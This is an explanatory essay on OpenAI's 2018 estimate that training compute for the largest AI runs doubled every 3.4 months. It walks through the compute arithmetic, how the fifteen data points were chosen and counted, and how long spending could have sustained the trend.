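# OpenAI's 2018 training-compute trend as a reason to expect larger language models

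## Training compute, model size and the argument from the trend

In May 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco, published *AI and compute*. It estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold. The biggest runs on OpenAI's chart trained programs to play board games. Growth that fast nonetheless suggested that language models, the programs that learn to predict text and that chatbots now run on, would become much larger if developers kept multiplying the computation they used for training. This inference has more steps than first appears, and explaining them requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

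### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long sequence of additions and multiplications that uses adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. At the start of training, the parameters are random. The developer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Computing the prediction is called the forward pass. The backward pass then calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the prediction's error. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch of text. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

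Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a unit of speed, operations per second.) OpenAI reported its figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also an amount expressed as a rate multiplied by a time.

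Estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two, depending on how operations are counted. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, which some authors count as one operation and others as two. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, counts two, as did OpenAI in 2018.

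*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more than a million petaflop/s-days.

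### Six operations per parameter per token

For language models that follow the transformer design, which has dominated the field since shortly after its publication in 2017, a short rule gives the training compute to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about six training operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because each layer requires two calculations of the same size as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the second finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward calculations.

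GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, makes a convenient worked example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. So:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine doing 10^15 useful operations every second would have needed about ten years. (Brown and colleagues start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10^23.)

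The rule leaves out some computation, chiefly the part of the attention step that grows with the length of the passage. In this step, the model relates each token to earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted attention computation is less than 2% of the forward pass for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and passages of 2,048 tokens. Researchers still use the factor of six, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling.

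The rule can fail badly outside ordinary transformers. Google's T5 uses only half its parameters on any given token, so Brown and colleagues use a factor of three for it. Image classifiers deviate far more, and in the other direction, because a convolutional network applies the same parameters repeatedly across the picture. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) describes networks of this kind, the largest of which had 829 million parameters and did 153 billion multiply-add pairs per image. That is about 370 operations per parameter in the forward pass alone, compared with two per token for a language model.

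Even within the family where the rule works, a compute figure does not fix a model's size. The same budget can buy a big model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Brown and colleagues' own estimates include a neat case:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (Google) | 355 million | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10^20 | 6 |
| RoBERTa-Large (Facebook) | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10^21 | 49 |
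| GPT-3, 2.7-billion version | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 55 |
| GPT-3, full size | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,640 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is more than seven times the size of RoBERTa-Large, but training it took nearly the same compute. RoBERTa-Large took eight times as much compute to train as BERT-Large, which is the same size.

### Doubling times, Moore's law and the models of 2018

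If compute doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. For a doubling time of 3.4 months, that factor is about 11.5, which OpenAI rounded to "roughly a factor of 10 each year".

Growth in training compute is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. Some people quote a doubling time of 18 months, which gives 1.59 a year. OpenAI's post at first used 18 months, under which chips would have improved 12-fold over the period. A passage in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves this version. The later text uses two years and 7-fold. The choice hardly matters because both figures are tiny compared with the 300,000-fold growth in training compute.

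The comparison with Moore's law is imperfect, though, because Moore's law concerns a single chip, while training compute adds up the work of every chip over the whole training run. A developer can therefore outpace Moore's law by buying more chips or training for longer, so growth in training compute partly reflects how much developers spend.

Small differences in doubling time produce very large differences in extrapolated growth. Over five years, training compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months, and less than sixfold if it doubles every two years.

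In 2018, two years before GPT-3, most heavy users of compute were not training language models. To teach AlphaZero chess, shogi and Go, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). OpenAI was training OpenAI Five, a team of networks that played the video game Dota 2, on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) and 128,000 ordinary processor cores (OpenAI, 2018). Facebook trained image classifiers on up to 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and one of them took about 22 days on 336 GPUs. The first GPT, which OpenAI released in June 2018, was trained on a few thousand books for a month using eight GPUs. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI Five had used 800 petaflop/s-days after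 ten months of training.

Those projects also show that compute and model size can be only loosely related across fields. In June 2018, OpenAI Five's parameters took up 58 megabytes, which is about 15 million parameters if each took four bytes. The first GPT had about 100 million parameters but was trained on a tiny fraction of the hardware.

### Input trends and scaling laws

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time describes an input trend, meaning a trend in what goes into making AI systems, such as compute, money or data. OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the factors behind progress, and charted compute because it is the easiest to measure. A chart of an input trend plots the input over time and doesn't show how well the systems perform.

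A scaling law relates a model's performance to its inputs and does not include time. Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They found that the loss falls as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, provided that the other inputs are not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. For example, doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%.

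Such regularities were already known when OpenAI published its trend. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits Hestness and colleagues with showing in 2017 that performance often varies predictably with model size, data and compute. Mahajan and colleagues, writing in the same month as OpenAI, found that multiplying the number of training images by a given factor raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, though the gains began to fall short of that pattern between one billion and 3.5 billion images.

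Growth in training compute could stop even if the scaling law still held. Investors might lose patience, for example, and the law would still accurately describe how much more compute would have improved the models. Spending could also continue after more compute had stopped producing much improvement. Evidence for the compute trend is therefore weak evidence for the scaling law, and vice versa, so an argument from the 2018 trend to better models needs evidence for both.

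### The argument in six premises

OpenAI's post concluded that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities", but it made no forecast about language models. Inferring from the trend that far larger and more capable language models are coming requires six premises.

1. The measurement is right. OpenAI estimated the compute behind a selection of well-known results and took the doubling time from the fitted line, the straight line through all the points on a logarithmic chart. If the selection or the estimates mislead, every projection inherits the error, and compounds it.

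2. The growth can be paid for. Spending has to rise wherever compute grows faster than price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. At 11.5 times a year, this becomes a serious constraint quickly.

3. The growth continues. A line through past results describes the past. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and also wrote that past trends were "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue".

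4. The growth reaches language models. OpenAI drew its line through results from vision, speech, translation and games. Only some of them were record runs, meaning runs that used more compute than any earlier one in any field of AI, and the largest of all were game-playing systems. Such systems could have gone on setting the records while language models stayed on eight GPUs.

5. Compute turns into parameters. Suppose that compute grows 133-fold, as it would in two years at OpenAI's rate. By the rule of six, a developer who keeps the number of tokens fixed can train a model 133 times larger. One who raises parameters and tokens in equal proportion gets a model only 11.5 times larger.

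6. Larger models are abler. They do better at things people care about, by a margin worth having.

The first five premises, if they all hold, imply only that models will get larger. They are compatible with a model a hundred times the size of its predecessor that is barely more useful, so the sixth is needed to conclude that larger models will be better. Not all researchers took the sixth premise for granted. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a meeting on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its new abilities had come merely from scaling up the model and its data.

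The premises also differ in what happens when they fail. If compute grows more slowly than OpenAI measured, or its growth slows later, larger models will still come, but later or not as large. A failure of the fourth premise is worse, because the trend then has no bearing on language models. If the fifth fails because developers use their extra compute to train on more text, the forecast of far larger models is wrong, but the models may still improve. Someone who cares only about ability could leave out parameters and argue directly from compute to performance, which is roughly what OpenAI did in 2018 when it wrote that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many domains.

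## How OpenAI measured a 3.4-month doubling

The 3.4-month figure comes from fifteen data points that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez assembled for OpenAI's May 2018 post. They had to decide which systems to include and what to count.

### The fifteen systems

AlexNet, near the start of the chart, is the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The highest point is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program of October 2017 that learned Go purely by playing against itself. Eight of the fifteen are image classifiers or methods for building better ones, four play games, two translate and one transcribes speech.

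OpenAI picked results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate how much. Picking heavy users is legitimate when the claim concerns the largest runs, but "for their time" leaves room for judgement, and at least one choice looks odd. The chart includes DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, even though it needed only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about half a percent of AlexNet's compute. The original transformer of June 2017 used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, over 3,000 times as much as DQN, yet OpenAI put it in a separate list of results that needed only modest compute. Including DQN makes the fitted line steeper because it is an early point with low compute. In an early reaction included in Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, Quartz reporter Dave Gershgorn said the most interesting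 thing about the chart was how much of an outlier DQN remained.

The chart also omits important systems because too little information about them was published. One is AlphaGo, the earlier program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) still lacked the information to compare it with its successors. OpenAI also thought companies might already be training at AlphaGo Zero's scale for their own products. The chart therefore shows the largest documented runs, and the true record may have been higher at any date.

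### Two ways of counting

OpenAI's preferred method was to count the operations in the model itself. AlexNet does about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs to process one image. That is twice as many single operations, and including the backward pass triples the total. The training set had 1.2 million images, and the network went through all of them 90 times (each such pass is an "epoch"). Multiplying all this together gives:

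(0.75 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own total is 0.0054, presumably because it worked from less rounded inputs.

Many papers do not describe the model well enough for this. For those, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, then corrected for the fact that chips never run at their advertised speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. It usually assumed that a GPU does useful work at 33% of its peak rate. AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second:

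2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounded this up slightly to 0.0058. The 33% is the least certain figure in the calculation. OpenAI based it on its own experience, and instead used 17% for ordinary processors and 50% for a speech recogniser called DeepSpeech2.

For five systems, OpenAI published both calculations:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
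|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images, 2012) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation, 2014) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images, 2014) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech, 2015) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 22 | 31 |

The two methods differ by at most a factor of about 1.4, which is smaller than the factor of two to three that OpenAI claimed for its accuracy. In most cases, OpenAI also confirmed the estimate with the system's authors.

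OpenAI's worked example for Seq2Seq gives 0.085 petaflop/s-days, but the factors it lists multiply to 0.13. Hernandez and Brown also attribute to the 2018 post a figure of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP for Seq2Seq, or 0.46 petaflop/s-days, which is about five times the worked example's result. Because Seq2Seq falls in the middle of the period, an error in its value has little effect on the slope of the line or the doubling time. The discrepancies do suggest that OpenAI aimed for accuracy "within a factor of two to three" but could not guarantee it.

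A more serious worry is that the largest compute estimates are the least well checked. For Xception, an image classifier, and for Google's translation system, OpenAI published only the chip-time estimate. For AlphaGo Zero, it published no calculation. The value, about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, appears only as a point on the chart, though it fits the 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet given in the chart's heading. An outsider would struggle to reproduce it because DeepMind did not publish how many machines played the practice games. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates from the number of games, assuming 211 moves in each, that they required 6,380 of Google's TPU chips. That estimate is for a smaller version of the program that trained for three days, rather than the larger version that trained for about 40 days.

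OpenAI also counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, regardless of numerical precision. An 8-bit multiplication on a specialised chip therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one on AlexNet's GPUs, although it takes far fewer resources. Some of the measured growth may reflect a shift to lower-precision operations.

### The fitted line and its corrections

According to the chart's original caption, which AI Impacts preserves, the fitted line had a doubling time of 3.43 months. The text of the post first said 3.5 months. OpenAI later changed this to 3.4, which matches the caption, without changing the estimate itself. The correction to the Moore's law figure affected only the comparison with Moore's law.

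A rough refit to thirteen of the fifteen systems, using ordinary least squares and dates of first publication, gives a doubling time of about 3.2 months. It omits GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot, because no values are available for them. AlphaZero's value is derived from AlphaGo Zero's, since Hernandez and Brown report that the 2018 analysis put it 4.4 times lower. Leaving out DQN raises the doubling time to 3.6 months, and leaving out the two Go programs instead raises it to 3.7. The conventional 95% interval for the thirteen-system fit is about 2.4 to 4.8 months, but it assumes that the systems are a random sample, which they aren't.

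OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time holds up reasonably well against larger datasets for the period it covered, though its precision does not. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 systems between AlexNet and AlphaZero, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2 months. The same paper found slower growth for 2010 to 2022 as a whole, with a doubling time of about six months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports nearly the same rate, 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

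### The addendum of November 2019

OpenAI returned to the subject eighteen months later. Girish Sastry and three colleagues added ten or so older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, a very simple early neural network, and including a backgammon program and a reader of handwritten digits. Compute in these older results doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law. Sastry and colleagues concluded that there had been two eras, one up to 2012 and a much faster one since. They also noted that the "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, barely show in the data. (They counted only systems that learn, so the hand-written expert systems that attracted much of the early investment are absent.)

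The older estimates are cruder, because OpenAI aimed only to get them right within a factor of ten. Doubling every two years for 53 years gives about 26 doublings, and a tenfold error at one end adds or removes only about three, so the doubling time would still be between 21 and 28 months. The date of the break is less certain than the change of pace, because 2012 is also where the two datasets join.

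The addendum strengthened the case that growth after 2012 was unusual, but it added no evidence for the 3.4-month doubling time. OpenAI described the modern era as running "from 2012 to now", but its 2019 chart has no system later than AlphaZero, from December 2017. *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before* (2019), a news story published the same month as the addendum, pointed out that the chart left out the prominent language models BERT and GPT-2 and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar. The story also said the 300,000-fold growth had happened in the last seven years. It happened in the first five of those years, and the chart has no data for the last two.

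### Changing the endpoint

A cruder test than refitting the line is to start from AlexNet in September 2012, pick a single later system, and ask what doubling time connects them. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their compute. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 / 0.0058, or about 320,000 times AlexNet's compute, which is 18.3 doublings. They took 61 months, so each took 3.3 months. Here is the same calculation for five endpoints:

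| Endpoint | Published | Petaflop/s-days | Doublings since AlexNet | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 12-fold |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 79 | 13.7 | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | about 420 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 8-fold |
| Neural architecture search | November 2016 | 22 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 7-fold |
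| Xception | October 2016 | 5 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 5-fold |

Using 0.0054 for AlexNet instead of 0.0058 changes none of these doubling times by more than about 0.05 months.

The endpoints are not equally good. OpenAI's claim was about the largest runs, and only AlphaGo Zero and the translation system were the largest on the chart when they appeared. Both give a doubling time close to 3.4 months. Xception and the architecture search came out within two months of the translation system and used far less compute, so they would be expected to give a slower rate. Anyone measuring the growth of record runs can reasonably ignore the bottom of the table, but that leaves only two systems, and both have problems.

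Because the trend covers a long period, errors in the individual estimates change the doubling time only modestly. If OpenAI had AlphaGo Zero wrong by a factor of three, that would be 1.6 doublings out of 18, and the doubling time would lie between 3.1 and 3.6 months. Errors of a factor of three at both ends, in opposite directions, would widen the range to between 2.8 and 4.0 months. A long period does not make up for counting different things at the two ends, though, which is a difficulty with the large systems.

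### What counts as one run

OpenAI wrote that the relevant number was "the amount of compute that is used to train a single model". AlexNet is an easy case because it was one network, trained once on existing pictures. The big runs at the other end of the chart are all more complicated.

Neural architecture search is the clearest example. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le built a small "controller" network that proposes designs for image classifiers. Their system trained each proposed design for 50 epochs on small images, measured its accuracy, and adjusted the controller to propose better ones. It trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The search took 28 days, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). OpenAI's figure of 22 petaflop/s-days covers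 all 12,800 networks. Each network took an average of about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's compute.

The sum can be defended because the controller is itself a network that learns from the results of training the others, so the search is in a sense one very large training run for the controller. But the useful product was a design for a classifier, which Zoph and Le still had to tune and train fully after the search. OpenAI left that later compute out of its calculation. Counting a single candidate network instead of the whole search would lengthen the doubling time of the thirteen-point line from 3.2 to 3.7 months.

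OpenAI was not consistent about this either. It ignored ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose outputs are combined. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that Google's best published translation result came from an ensemble of eight models. OpenAI counted only one of those eight, but it counted all 12,800 of Zoph and Le's image classifiers, even though they discarded nearly all of them.

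The translation figure has a bigger problem, because it relies on a guess about the model that Google trained for its actual translation service. Google trained its basic model for a public English–French benchmark in about six days on 96 GPUs, then refined it for about three more. At 33% utilisation, those nine days come to 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but OpenAI's figure is 79. The service's datasets were between 100 and 1,000 times larger than the benchmark's, and OpenAI assumed that the model went through them once instead of ten times. That makes 10 to 100 times as much training, and OpenAI used the geometric mean, √(10 × 100), or about 32, as its multiplier.

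This guess is reasonable, and the paper confirms that Google trained its production models for more steps, though it doesn't say how many. The low end of OpenAI's range would put the run at 24 petaflop/s-days and the doubling time since AlexNet at 4.0 months, while the high end would put them at 240 petaflop/s-days and 3.1 months. The nine days also include the refinement stage, which Google did not use in its experiments on production data. Two years later, Hernandez and Brown used a figure of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.6 petaflop/s-days, for the benchmark model. That is a fiftieth of the number on the chart and matches six days of training on 96 GPUs. With the benchmark model as the endpoint, the doubling time is 5.9 months.

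All this affects the fitted line less than the endpoint test. Removing the factor of 32 increases the thirteen-point line's doubling time only from 3.2 to 3.4 months. Also counting the architecture search as one network increases it to 3.9 months.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing games. It played 29 million of them in the 40-day run, and before each move it ran its network many times to search through possible continuations. The network then learned from the finished games. DeepMind has not published how the compute was divided between playing and training, but AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used 5,000 chips for playing and 64 for training. If AlphaGo Zero's compute was split in the same proportion (a rough guess, since the playing and training chips were of different kinds), training took something like 20 petaflop/s-days. Counting only that compute, the doubling time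 since AlexNet would be over five months.

Excluding the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself would be unreasonable if the question is how much computing a developer was willing to spend on one system, because without them it would have had nothing to learn from. Including them is more doubtful if the question is how big a network people could train. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled, and OpenAI's count rightly leaves out that labour. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own data, and the computing this took makes up nearly all of its figure. This difference matters for anyone using the chart to predict the size of language models, which learn mainly from text that people have already written.

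The estimates also depend on which training run is counted and when it ends. *Xception* (2016) describes experiments on two datasets, a public one that took about three days per network and a much larger internal one that took over a month. OpenAI used the month-long run, which came to 5 petaflop/s-days, and the three-day run would have come to 0.5. The month-long runs stopped early, and training to full convergence would have taken more than three months, at least tripling the figure. AlphaZero, by contrast, matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 steps but trained for 700,000. For a single system, choices like these can change the estimate more than the difference between the two counting methods.

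### Tenfold a year and 3.4 months

The data support growth of about tenfold a year well, though fivefold or fifteenfold would not be a great surprise. No plausible correction brings the growth close to Moore's law. If training compute had doubled every two years after AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero would have used 0.034 petaflop/s-days, about 1/55,000 of OpenAI's estimate. Even if it had doubled every six months, the estimate would be 280 times too high. Leaving the practice games out of the estimate could account for much of that difference, but OpenAI included them deliberately.

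The data are too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of 3.4 months from one of 3 or 4 months. If compute had grown exactly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 700 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's estimate is 2.6 times higher, a difference within its stated margin of error. A range of three to five months better fits the evidence from fifteen hand-picked systems, and the upper half of that range becomes more likely the more strictly the count is limited to single models trained once.

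A difference of a month or two in the estimated doubling time hardly matters for describing the past, but extrapolation magnifies it. In July 2018, AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* extended the trend by up to ten years and reached 5 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. If compute doubled every five months instead of every 3.5, the projected training run would be more than a thousand times smaller.

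## What drove the growth and how long it could be paid for

Under the chip-time method, training compute can grow through more chips, faster chips, better utilisation or longer runs. Developers have to pay for any growth that falling chip prices do not cover. Growth of about tenfold a year therefore depended on both engineering and spending.

### Chips, speed and time

OpenAI's chip-time calculations give the components for three of the image projects on its chart:

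| System | Chips | Peak speed per chip (10^12 operations a second) | Days | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 0.0058 |
| Xception (2016) | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 31 |

The architecture search used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet, each 2.7 times as fast, for five times as long. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, extra chips account for about 70% of the growth, longer running time for 19% and faster chips for 11%. For Xception, extra chips account for half and the other two for about a quarter each. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation for all three, so these shares leave out any improvement in utilisation. They fit OpenAI's summary that custom hardware helped, but that the main cause was researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

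Data parallelism, the standard method of training on many chips, gives diminishing returns as chips are added. Each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the batch, and the chips combine their results before each update. Adding chips means using larger batches, and past a certain size a larger batch hardly improves the update. Most results on OpenAI's chart from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. Large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, and OpenAI thought these diminishing returns gave developers little reason to use more.

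From 2016, researchers found ways around the limits on parallel training. They learned to train with huge batches and turned to methods that divide into separate jobs, such as architecture search and expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero used to learn from its own games. Thousands of chips can train separate candidate networks or play separate games while exchanging little data. OpenAI wrote that the limits had risen "at least for some applications". The qualification matters because training one big network is much harder to spread over thousands of chips than playing a few million games of Go.

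The sources of growth have since become more even. Epoch AI fitted trends to models released from 2018 on that were among the ten largest by training compute at the time. The number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Extra chips account for about 40% of the total growth and longer runs for about a third. Better utilisation may have added another 1.1-fold a year, though only 22 models had usable figures. Runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate for long. If they start at one month and grow 1.5-fold a year, they will take a full year after about six years, and chips would be well on the way to obsolete by the end of a run that long.

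### OpenAI's reasons for expecting more

OpenAI gave several reasons in 2018 why the growth could continue. Many start-ups were designing chips for AI, and some claimed that within a year or two they would greatly increase the number of operations per watt, which tends to rise with operations per dollar. Developers might also reconfigure existing hardware to do the same work more cheaply. Finally, they could combine the new ways of using chips in parallel, which would multiply the number of chips they could use at once. For example, an architecture search that trains 1,000 candidates in parallel, each on 100 chips, uses 100,000 chips.

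The financial reasons were stronger. OpenAI believed that the hardware used for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and each run accounted for only a fraction of that cost. Most neural-network computing went into running finished models for users, so large companies could divert far bigger fleets of chips to training or afford to buy them. The world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware, so OpenAI judged that "absolute limits remain far away".

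Spending on a single training run was far below its limits in 2018, but at the trend's rate of growth it would reach them within several years. Suppose the hardware for a record run cost $5 million in 2018. The whole world's hardware budget, taken as a trillion dollars, is 200,000 times as much, or 5.3 tenfold increases. At tenfold a year, a single run would absorb that budget in a little over five years, and falling prices would delay this by only a year or so. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. It expected the trend to last "several more years", which is compatible with this arithmetic, but it did not say when the limit would be reached.

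### Carey's ceiling

Ryan Carey estimated how long the growth could be paid for in a guest post that AI Impacts published in July 2018. To do this, Carey needed to know how fast the cost of record training runs was rising, what such a run cost at the time, and the most anyone could spend on one. The post also compares the projected compute with estimates for the human brain.

At OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, compute rises tenfold every 3.5 × log₂(10) / 12 = 0.97 years. Carey took a range for the price of computation from AI Impacts' earlier work. The price had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but the recent rate was closer to tenfold every 12 years.

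The starting point was AlphaGo Zero, at an estimated cost of roughly $10 million including preliminary experiments. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said its hardware cost up to $35 million and was also used for other projects, which suggested $10 million to $30 million for AlphaGo Zero. Renting the chips at Google's public price would also have cost $35 million, but Carey thought Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, which suggested $3 million to $10 million. The $10 million estimate is the only figure that falls in both ranges.

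Carey set the spending limit for a private company at $20 billion, close to the yearly research budget of Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion). The limit for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, based on the precedents of the Apollo programme, at about 0.5% of GDP in its peak year, and the Manhattan Project, at about 1%. But the source Carey quotes for the Manhattan Project compares its total cost over three years with a single year's GDP, so the 1% limit is higher than either precedent.

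Growth rates can be subtracted only if they are in the same units, here orders of magnitude per year. Compute grows by 1/0.97 = 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and its price falls by 1/12 or 1/4 of an order of magnitude a year. The cost of a record run therefore grows by 0.95 or 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, which is a tenfold rise every 1.05 or 1.28 years. In the third footnote, Carey gets 1.13 and 1.39 years by mistakenly subtracting 1/12 and 1/4 from 0.97, which is the number of years per order of magnitude, instead of from 1.03. The error changes the results only slightly because 0.97 is close to its reciprocal.

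Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or about 3.3 tenfold increases, and reaching $200 billion takes one more. Carey also allowed for specialised chips that might make computation 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual decline, which would add another three tenfold increases in computation.

| Limit on one run | Tenfolds above $10 million | Years, as Carey calculated | Years, corrected |
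|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a company) | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion (1% of US GDP) | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | 7.3 | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

Carey summarised the result as 3.5 to 10 years at most. The correction lowers the 10 to 9.3 and changes nothing else of importance. Carey added that the trend could continue for much more than a decade only if the economy itself grew tenfold or more each year. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology, a prediction Carey called bold. On the corrected figures, no company could have funded the trend for five years, and the US government would have been near its limit.

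Other choices in the calculation matter more than the slip. Carey appears to count the years from the date of writing, but AlphaGo Zero was already nine months old, and counting from its publication makes every date nine months earlier. The $10 million figure for AlphaGo Zero may also be too high. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final run at $600,000. Part of the gap is there because Carey included preliminary experiments, but starting from $600,000 adds 1.2 tenfold increases in cost, or 1.3 to 1.6 years.

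The doubling time matters most. The data behind OpenAI's chart fit any doubling time from three to five months. At five months, the cost of a record run takes 1.6 to 2.1 years to rise tenfold, a company can keep pace for 5 to 7 years, and the government can for about 7 to 9, even without better chips. A ceiling in the early 2020s therefore depended on the fast end of the measured range, but even at the slow end, growth would reach a ceiling within about a decade, barring a revolution in chips.

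### Rental prices and the supply of chips

Three and a half years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The report shares its main title with OpenAI's post. They priced compute at rental rates. A third-generation Google TPU running at its advertised peak took about 57 hours to do one petaflop/s-day, at a cost of about $450.

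Lohn and Musser calculated that a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million to train. They called this a large price but "not unobtainable", since governments had paid far more for basic science. If the trend continued, however, training a model on the trend line would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, and as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. By June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States. They concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

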